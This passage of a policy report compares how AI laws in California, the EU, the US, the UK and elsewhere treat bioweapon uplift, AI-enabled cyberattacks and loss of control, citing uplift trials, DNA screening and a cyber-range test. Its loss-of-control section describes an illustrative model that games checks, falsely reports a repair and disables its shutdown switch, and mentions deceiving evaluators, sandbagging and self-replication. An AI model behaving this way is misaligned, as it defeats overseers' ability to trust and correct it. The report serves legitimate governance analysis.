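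The entry does not exclude public information, but the word "significantly" partly has the same effect, because a model that repeats a textbook hardly lowers a barrier.

At a minimum, signatories must complete a full assessment before they place a model on the market. They identify the risk, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable under criteria they write themselves. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Their frameworks must divide the risk into tiers, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. They report the results to the AI Office.

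The Code also differs from California law in how it treats existing models. A signatory can skip some publication duties if it shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. This saves work on minor releases but makes the choice of reference model important.

### How an uplift test works

An uplift test compares people who have a model with people who don't. Researchers recruit volunteers with similar skills and randomly assign them to the two groups. Both groups attempt the same harmless tasks, which resemble steps in making a weapon, and the researchers measure the difference in success. The group without the model can still use a search engine, so the baseline is nearly the same as in California's exclusion.

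*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the trial had 153 people with little laboratory experience work on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Assessors judged each result without knowing which group it came from.

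Four people in the model group completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group:

uplift = (4/77) / (5/76) = 5.2% / 6.6% ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference. But with only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly reduced the success rate or doubled it. Even if ten people in the model group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

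The partial results suggest a modest benefit. Model users were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to trace the main result to the bad advice that the models often gave. Many readers had taken the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practice. On one task, 60 people in the model group got as far as requesting materials, but 31 of them ended up using materials or a method that could not have worked. Of the other 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Models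 from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about the models on sale now, though it remains good evidence about those from mid-2025.

The effect is much larger for tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on eight sets of biological problems from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose by a factor closer to 3.5.

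These trials still omit parts of the danger. Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and both studies recruited novices. A regulator also can't determine from an uplift figure alone when to intervene. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A legal threshold for uplift would have to rest on a judgement like that, and neither SB 53 nor the Code sets one.

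Few governments call for such evidence. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation in their twenty jurisdictions, but human uplift testing appears in only two instruments: the EU Code and the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 account of its approach to evaluations. Both depend on companies agreeing to take part. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, only one concerns CBRN.

Eleven provisions on risk assessment mention CBRN uplift. Five are in EU instruments that apply to model developers, and one is in Singapore's voluntary AI Verify testing framework. Taiwan's 2026 classification framework gives sectoral authorities a standing mandate to classify risks, including CBRN uplift. The number that mention loss of control is also eleven, so by this count these governments don't favour misuse over misalignment. However, the count omits most of the law on biological and chemical weapons,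 because that law doesn't mention AI.

### Older law on weapons, pathogens and exports

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 oblige their member states to ban these weapons at home. The UK did so in the Biological Weapons Act 1974 and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, and the US in its federal criminal code. Someone who builds a weapon with a chatbot's help commits the same crime as someone who builds one without it, and attempts and conspiracies are also crimes. But the main US offence on biological weapons requires knowledge, which a chatbot's developer usually lacks when its model helps a stranger build a weapon.

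Controls on dangerous pathogens restrict who may hold listed organisms and toxins. They are effective against someone who needs a laboratory sample, but less effective against someone who can build the organism from ordered DNA. Export controls cover equipment and some technical information, though the US rules exempt published information, much as California's exclusion does. Rules also govern research, including one from July 2026 described in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

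These laws cover the attacker, the laboratory and the exporter. None of them makes a developer test a model before release.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A person who designs a pathogen on a computer still needs physical DNA, which most people buy from suppliers. When suppliers screen an order, they compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Of the older controls, screening comes closest to replacing a rule on AI, because it can block an attack no matter which model gave the advice.

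Nucleic acid synthesis screening in the United States began voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private organisations developed screening software. The government made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024, according to ASPR's official page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework.

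The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out its terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

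It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A lone attacker with some laboratory training, the standard example of this risk, is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Such a person would be screened only if the supplier screened every customer, and nothing requires that. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, relays further criticisms from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects to the exemption for sequences under 50 nucleotides, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rule on benchtop machines covers new ones but not the many already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the standards institute will have the money for its new tasks.

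Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap for private buyers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that other firms would operate, but the leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would do the screening, signed too. A law covering the whole American market might also change practice abroad. Hopkins argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that foreign suppliers could adopt screening to keep access to American customers.

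The UK has no equivalent duty. Its government published screening guidance in 2024, which suppliers follow voluntarily. Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that Britain was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene-making technology to prevent misuse for biological weapons. Until that plan becomes law, a coder should record it as a proposal. The EU is at a similar stage. The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026).

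Most screening software looks for similarity to known threats, so it may miss sequences that AI protein-design models have made to look different but work in the same way. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four recently patched tools on fragments of such sequences. Two detected the fragments reliably down to 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two. These results are reassuring for the redesigns tested, but Horvitz calls for new methods because design models keep improving.

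### When another law already covers the risk

A country with strict DNA screening but no AI statute would score 0 in a table built only from AI laws. Even if the table included older laws, a rule for DNA suppliers could not reach the top two levels of the scale, because those levels count only duties on developers. Such a rule might still prevent more attacks than a published safety framework does.

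Legislators may leave biological weapons out of an AI law because they think criminal law and pathogen controls are enough, or because nobody raised the subject, and the text of the law would be the same either way. A coder can look for a cross-reference or committee report that gives the reason. If there is none, the coder should record the omission without assigning a motive. Keeping separate entries for AI rules and related laws avoids assuming either reason.

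| Regime | CBRN in AI rules | Level for AI rules | Screening of synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Named in the statute | 4 | Federal policy applies |
| New York and Illinois | Named, in nearly the same words | 4 from 1 January 2027 | Federal policy applies |
| US federal government | No frontier statute; voluntary testing agreements | 2 at most | Duty on federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027 |
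| EU | Named in the Code; Article 55 covers systemic risk in general | 3 if the text must name the risk, 4 on a functional reading | Proposed |
| UK | Named in the institute's testing and in guidance | 2 | Voluntary |

The second entry also changes how the risks compare, not just how the countries do. Biological and chemical weapons have been covered by related law for half a century, while loss of control has very little related law. The AI instruments that Schwab and colleagues counted mention the two risks equally often, but a count that included older law would find far more coverage of weapons. The claim that governments attend to misuse more than to misalignment therefore has more support in law as a whole than in AI law alone.

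However, older laws are only a partial substitute for rules on AI developers. DNA screening does not cover chemical weapons, and a criminal penalty may not deter an attacker who expects to die. Only rules for developers can address an AI model's advice before someone acts on it.

### Biological models below the thresholds

The frontier laws apply to general models, but some of the most relevant tools are specialised. Biological models are trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and they can predict the effects of a mutation or propose new sequences. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have used two of them, Evo and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

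Evo 2 trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters. If each base pair counts as one token, the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about 2% of California's. A larger version would probably not be covered either. SB 53, as archived by AGORA, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that produces only DNA sequences fits that definition poorly. The EU can designate models below its threshold, but this power adds little coverage because it applies only to general-purpose models.

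The gap is narrower when a chatbot operates the specialised tool. A chatbot that ran a biological model for an inexperienced user could fall under SB 53 if it materially contributed to the harm. The Code also directs signatories to consider other software that their models may be integrated into. Neither covers an expert who runs the biological model directly.

There is a good case for giving these models different rules. Their makers are often academic groups, so a regime built around companies with $500 million in revenue makes little sense for them. A lower compute threshold would cover many harmless models. Chan and colleagues add that safety methods for chatbots transfer poorly to biological models. Evo 2's developers, for instance, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability with further training. The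 review recommends thresholds based on what a model can do, with proportionate duties. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats biological AI tools, biological data and DNA synthesis as separate subjects for policy. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller models may one day need further legislation.

But different rules won't cover the risk until governments enact them, and delay makes them less effective. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the advanced tools it examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. A future licensing rule could restrict new releases but could not recall copies people have already downloaded.

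## Cyberattacks

Drafters who write about cyber risk may mean any of three situations, whereas those who write about AI and biological weapons have one kind of wrongdoer in mind. A regime can cover one of the three cyber situations and miss the others.

In an assisted attack, a person breaks into computers with a model's help. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, has seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers are exploiting old weaknesses with software adapted from authorised security testing, which they run using cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

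In an autonomous attack, the model acts without a person steering it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute counted nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs.

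The AI system can also be the target of an attack, for instance when someone steals its weights or tampers with it. Article 55's duty to protect the model and SB 53's requirement that developers describe how they secure model weights both address this risk. Such provisions need to be counted separately from those on attacks by AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative ranked security vulnerabilities in AI systems among the most covered risks, but that ranking offers very little evidence about the coverage of attacks by AI.

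### California's condition on human oversight

SB 53 counts a cyberattack towards catastrophic risk only if the model engages in it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In AGORA's archived text, this phrase comes before both halves of the clause, so it applies to cyberattacks as well as the other listed crimes. Summaries tend to omit this limit. For example, CSIS lists cyberattacks separately from "serious crimes with minimal human control", which suggests that the state bills cover every kind of cyberattack.

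Suppose an extortion gang wants to shut down a group of hospitals. If its members ask a model to write malicious code and then launch the code themselves, the model hasn't engaged in the attack. If they run an agent and approve each stage, the agent has attacked, but under supervision. If they name the target, start the agent and leave it unattended, the attack probably qualifies under the Act, since giving an order is not the same as overseeing what follows. The attack is harder to classify if a gang member checks on the agent twice a day, and the Act defines neither "meaningful" nor "cyberattack".

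If oversight by the criminals themselves counts as "human oversight", the same damage is oddly covered or not depending on how attentive they are. Reading the phrase as oversight by someone responsible, such as the developer, would avoid this. The Act's findings give this wider reading some support, because they list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers from "malicious uses and malfunctions". But the clause requires only that the overseer be human. The legislature also covered "expert-level assistance" to a person in the clause on weapons, and could have used the same words for hacking but didn't. The narrow reading therefore seems stronger, and it very probably holds in New York and Illinois too, since both copied California's definition.

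The damage threshold is also a poor fit for cyberattacks. "Property" in the Act includes intangible property, so wiped data or stolen designs may count towards the $1 billion. Lost sales and cancelled operations can be the largest cost of a ransomware attack, but they fit the phrase "damage to, or loss of, property" much less well. The damage must also come from a single incident, and a campaign against 200 firms might count as 200 incidents. Gomez and others compared SB 53 with the EU's rules and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, according to a summary by Schwab and colleagues.

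The oversight condition may not matter much for testing before release. A model that can break into a network alone is likely to help a person do the same, so a developer that tests for autonomous attacks also gathers much of the evidence about assisted ones. The condition matters more for safeguards, because a developer guards against assisted attacks by screening users' requests and closing accounts, but has to contain its own agents to guard against autonomous ones. OpenAI's models have cyber safeguards, but on the narrow reading, SB 53 doesn't require a framework to include any against a hacker who supervises the model during an attack.

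California's definition covers hacking by an unsupervised model but largely omits hacking by people with a model's help. This is the opposite of what one would expect if it were true that governments regulate misuse and neglect misalignment.

### The European category of cyber offence

The EU Code has no such condition, so it would plainly cover attacks by a gang that closely supervised its agent. Its entry on cyber offence, in the European Commission's text, covers risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. As with CBRN, a model can qualify by lowering barriers to attacks or by increasing their impact. The examples include automating the discovery of vulnerabilities and scaling up attacks.

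Signatories to the Code consider human oversight as one of many possible sources of risk. Less oversight can raise the assessed risk, but an attack stays in the category however much oversight there is.

The words "large-scale sophisticated" could still exclude some attacks. In the NCSC's account of the current attacks, the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability, so a developer might argue that thousands of such attacks are large in scale but not sophisticated. The counterargument is that cheap, persistent agents lower the barrier to entry, which the text explicitly mentions. Autonomous attacks fit less neatly, since "enabling" suggests that the model helps somebody. But signatories must always assess loss of control as well, so an agent that attacks by itself would probably fall under at least one of the two categories.

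### Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian federal networks, did not.

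The White House then considered, for the first time in President Trump's second term, having the government review the most capable models before release. Officials argued over whether this review should be compulsory. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which models with serious security implications would be released only once "they've been proven safe". Such an order would have been close to a licensing requirement. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate between officials worried about national security and others who wanted to avoid restrictions. On 21 May, President Trump called off the signing of a draft order, saying that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order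 After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

Trump signed a revised executive order on 2 June that gives the government up to 30 days with a model. The abandoned draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists the shorter period and a consultative role for the Secretary of Commerce as the two notable changes.

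The order's scope is narrower than many descriptions suggest. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure for "covered frontier models":

1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to be covered. A developer can ask about a model that is still in development.
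3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The definition does not depend on training compute. It could cover a small model that hacks well, but would not cover an enormous one that helped with pathogens and not with hacking. The 30-day period is a maximum and ends when the model is released to partners, so the public may get it later. The order also states that nothing in the order's section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

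Much of the rest concerns defence. The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The Department of Homeland Security was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the arrangement is voluntary in form but has considerable machinery behind it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) goes further, calling it a "de facto" licensing system. That description has some merit, because a company that sells to the government may not feel free to refuse, especially since officials used export controls on 12 June to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. But the order sets no penalty for refusing, so the federal government is at level 2, voluntary testing,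 on the five-level scale.

Outsiders have learned little about how the arrangement works. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Days later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found many details still confidential. The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) describes the framework itself as unreleased.

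In mid-October, Conner still could not determine which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. In November, Britain's institute tested an OpenAI model before its release, so the framework did not prevent sharing in that case.

### The UK institute's December test

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where researchers can watch an attack without harming anyone. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range and imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted route for an attacker to find. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

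| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed in every run | n/a | n/a |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The title refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Even a success rate near 78% would be alarming at $168 a run.

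The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- The models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe the product that the public can use.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was there to notice the attack and respond.
- A misconfigured router gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.
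- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. A 15-hour run would give a security team plenty of time to intervene, and the test can't measure how often it would have succeeded. Because of the router fault, the models could skip part of the break-in. Neither problem explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any prediction about real companies.

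Progress has been very fast. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model could not complete another range built around industrial control systems, though AISI cautioned that it had got stuck on the range's ordinary office computing. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. The NCSC says the pace of progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation (NCSC, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

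The institute measured only autonomous attacks, not how much the same models would help a human attacker. It expects that a person steering the agent could improve the results.

### What the result obliges anyone to do

The institute found that its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out such capabilities in the model. The developer and a public body therefore agree that models on sale have a very dangerous capability when their safeguards are off, but the legal consequences are slight.

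Britain's AI Security Institute can publish its findings, and the National Cyber Security Centre can advise companies to improve their defences, but AI law gives neither the power to require OpenAI to change or withdraw a model.

Under California's SB 53, the test is not a critical safety incident, because it harmed nobody and any deception would have happened inside an evaluation. The finding still matters because the Act requires OpenAI to keep any promise in its safety framework of particular safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level, at least for autonomous attacks. When OpenAI releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. The Act does not let anyone stop the release. New York and Illinois will impose much the same duties from 1 January 2027.

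European law comes closest to imposing a continuing duty, because signatories of the Code must keep assessing and mitigating systemic risk after a model goes on the market. A result like this one could lead them to repeat the full assessment and, if they judged the risk unacceptable, add safeguards. But a provider could reasonably answer that the institute had switched the safeguards off, so the model it tested differs from the one on the market.

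Under the American order, the NSA could designate the models as covered, and OpenAI could then decide whether to cooperate.

| Regime | Assisted attacks | Autonomous attacks | Duty that the test result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1, on the narrow reading | 4 | Follow the developer's own framework |
| EU | 3 if the text must name the risk, 4 on a functional reading | the same, partly through loss of control | Take the result into account in continuing assessment |
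| US federal government | 2 | 2 | None |
| UK | 2 | 2 | None |

California's two scores are far apart, and a table with a single column for cyber risk would hide the difference.

### Computer-crime law as a substitute

Schwab and colleagues found nearly four times as many prohibitions on what people do with AI as on what a system can do in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and concluded that enforcement waits until harm has occurred. A ban on conduct punishes a computer break-in after it happens. It doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model that could carry one out, as a ban on capability would.

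Hacking is already a crime in the US under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and in Britain under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and both laws apply whatever tools the hacker uses. The June order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers.

Authorised testers use the same skills that compromised Zero Energy, but they look for weaknesses so that the owner can repair them. A law that forbade models to have these skills would therefore also take a defence away from the hospitals and banks that the order is supposed to help. Restricting who may use a model is more promising. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April, but none of the regimes compared here requires it.

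Computer-crime law substitutes for AI law best on assisted attacks, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. California's drafters may have had this in mind, though the bill's text doesn't say so. Like other criminal law, computer-crime law is weak against attackers who are anonymous or live abroad. It also targets the attacker, so the developer is still free to release the model untested. For biological weapons, DNA screening offers a second chance to stop an attack. The nearest equivalent for cyberattacks is patching, which has to happen on millions of separate machines. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and Martin reported in September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, but the NCSC had observed one by late November.

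Computer-crime law is weakest on autonomous attacks because its main offences depend on what a person intended or knew. A developer whose agent escapes a test and enters another company's network usually did not intend it to. California's SB 53 partly solves this problem by covering what a model does regardless of anyone's state of mind, but its thresholds are very high. If such an agent destroyed $300 million of data and injured nobody, prosecutors would struggle to find a defendant, and the damage would be less than a third of what California counts as a catastrophe, so the victims would have to sue.

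## Loss of control and misalignment

When an AI agent leaves a test and breaks into a stranger's network, the victims see a computer crime, but the developer also has to work out why its model did something nobody told it to do. Some AI laws name the outcome legislators fear, one European text names possible causes, and a few laws name behaviour that could give early warning. These are better coded separately, because a single column for loss of control would hide the differences.

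### Outcome, cause and warning signs

Loss of control is an outcome, and misalignment is one possible cause. Others include a badly built test environment and an operator who grants too much access. Warning signs, such as deceiving overseers or resisting shutdown, may do little harm themselves but suggest that worse could follow.

Suppose a company uses a model to maintain its servers. Training rewarded the model for passing checks, and it learned to pass them whether or not it had done the work. In March it reports a repair it never made. In June the engineers try to switch it off and find that it has disabled the switch. The flawed training is the cause, the false report is a warning sign, and the disabled switch is the outcome. A rule triggered only by loss of control would not apply until June. A rule on deception could require the company to act in March, and a rule on misalignment could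 require it to examine the model before using it.

There is a reasonable case for naming only the outcome, because researchers disagree about how a model might escape control, and a law that lists causes may omit the one that matters. A developer that has to prevent the outcome has to deal with every cause, at least in theory. But the outcome can be irreversible, so the law has to make developers look for causes in advance, and it's hard to look for causes that the law doesn't describe. Tests for misalignment are also scarce, so even an explicit duty to look for it would be hard to fulfil.

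### California names the outcome and some warning signs

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the statute, counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" towards catastrophic risk. Unlike the clause on cyberattacks, this one has no condition about human oversight. It also applies regardless of why the model evaded control, so it covers a model with a flaw from training as well as one that a saboteur altered. Because of the word "or", it would also cover a model that obeys its developer but evades the control of a hospital using it. A stolen copy run by a thief is different, because the developer has lost control of the copy but the model hasn't evaded anyone.

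The Act's thresholds for deaths and damage still apply, so developers have to consider evasion only where it could foreseeably contribute to a disaster of that size. This restricts the clause less than it might seem, because developers are assessing a future risk, and it's hard to put an upper limit on the harm an uncontrolled model might cause.

The Act's definitions and duties never mention misalignment. The closest it comes to a cause is the word "malfunctions" in its findings.

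The Act's reporting duty for critical safety incidents covers a model that deceives its developer, but not one that deceives a customer. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception is sensible, because developers who had to report every deception they provoked on purpose would have a reason to stop provoking it. But the exception doesn't cover all testing. A test of hacking skill isn't designed to elicit deception, so if a model deceived its developer during one, the developer might still have to report it. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the weakest part of the clause, because the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has increased and has an interest in finding that it hasn't. If a model openly resists shutdown and nobody gets hurt, the resistance isn't reportable by itself.

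SB 53 is stronger on internal use of models, which matters because a developer usually works with its newest model before anyone else does. A large frontier developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively internally. The developer must send summaries of the assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

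The public won't see these summaries, because the Act exempts them from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office will publish an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information on critical safety incidents. Readers might learn that a developer had reported a deceptive model, but not which developer.

### The European Code and what a model tends to do

The EU's Code of Practice covers all three elements. The European Commission's text lists misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking and self-replication among the possible sources of loss of control.

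The Code also distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do), and lists some of each as potential sources of risk. A model may be able to lie to its overseers but rarely do so. The listed propensities include misalignment with human intent or values, "lawlessness", harmful resistance to goal modification, and collusion with other models. The capabilities include evading human oversight and detecting when an evaluation is under way.

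Signatories have to take several steps that bear on misalignment:

- They run state-of-the-art evaluations of the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as its access to tools) and effects, as relevant to the risk. These must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.
- They use methods that minimise the chance of the model deceiving the evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming.
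- They judge the risk with a safety margin that allows for safeguards failing or being subverted.
- They proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if they find the risk acceptable.

The Code's rules on risk tiers leave a gap because signatories must define the tiers in terms of capabilities but can choose whether to include propensities. A company could therefore measure its model's tendency to deceive, as the Code requires, and then set tiers that ignore the result. It would still have to explain why its approach keeps the risk acceptable, and the AI Office could challenge a poor explanation, but the Code lets the company set the standard for acceptable risk.

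The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act supports this part of it more than the Act's general wording suggests. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources". If loss of control is a systemic risk and misalignment is a source of it, a provider that never looked for misalignment would struggle to show that it had complied with Article 55, even if it hadn't signed the Code.

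### How the wording spread among American states

CSIS finds that all the US state bills it compared address CBRN weapons, along with serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits with limited human control. SB 53 was the first to add loss of control, followed by Massachusetts's S. 2630, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. CSIS doesn't list Michigan's H.B. 4668 among the bills that cover loss of control. The Massachusetts bill was still at an early stage when CSIS made its comparison, so it gets no level on the scale. New York added loss of control only in the RAISE Act's final chapter amendment, after the legislature had already passed the act.

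Within about a year, loss of control went from absent to standard in American laws on frontier models. That is good evidence that the subject is politically acceptable, even if much of the spread came from legislatures copying one another.

Over the same period, legislators abandoned the most direct remedy, a "kill switch" provision on fully shutting down models and their derivatives. California's vetoed SB 1047 contained one, but none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York does. CSIS calls the provision one of the most controversial in SB 1047 and notes that it went well beyond anything negotiators considered for the EU's AI Act.

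Dropping the kill switch requirement probably weakened the laws less than it might appear. A developer can shut down only the copies it controls, so the switch wouldn't stop a model that had already copied itself to machines elsewhere. It would have helped in the more ordinary case of a model misbehaving on the developer's own servers. SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown procedure, but a developer that includes one in its framework must follow it.

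### One danger in four forms

Outside the United States and China, almost all duties to assess the risk of loss of control before release are European. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found eleven risk-assessment provisions that name loss of control. Five of these apply before release, all from the EU. Another four assign the assessment to a public authority, and none of those applies before release.

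Prohibitions show a different pattern. Schwab and colleagues found one on CBRN and none on offensive cyber capability, while loss of control accounts for more than half of the prohibitions in the most dangerous areas. But nearly three quarters of the loss-of-control prohibitions are in instruments from the United Arab Emirates, where the examples that the study gives come from ethics documents. The count is therefore weak evidence that governments worry more about runaway AI than about weapons.

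Four jurisdictions describe the danger quite differently. The last column shows how each description applies to a hypothetical AI agent that copies itself to a rented server without deceiving or hurting anyone.

| Jurisdiction | What the text restricts | Does the copying agent breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans | No |
| New South Wales | Self-replication, with a requirement for real-time kill switches | Probably |
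| India | Critical actions that an AI takes without human approval | Only if copying is a critical action |
| EU Code | Going ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable | Only if the developer went ahead despite finding the risk unacceptable |

Schwab and colleagues note that no two of these share a threshold or a trigger. A company could obey all four at once, but they are incompatible as a basis for a common rule because the same event is a violation in one place and has no legal consequence in another.

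New South Wales's 2026 AI Assessment Framework has the most concrete questions. Schwab and colleagues report that it has government agencies check whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. The state made the framework mandatory for its agencies through a circular. Only four provisions across all twenty jurisdictions include controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override a system. Three are in this framework and the fourth is in India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines.

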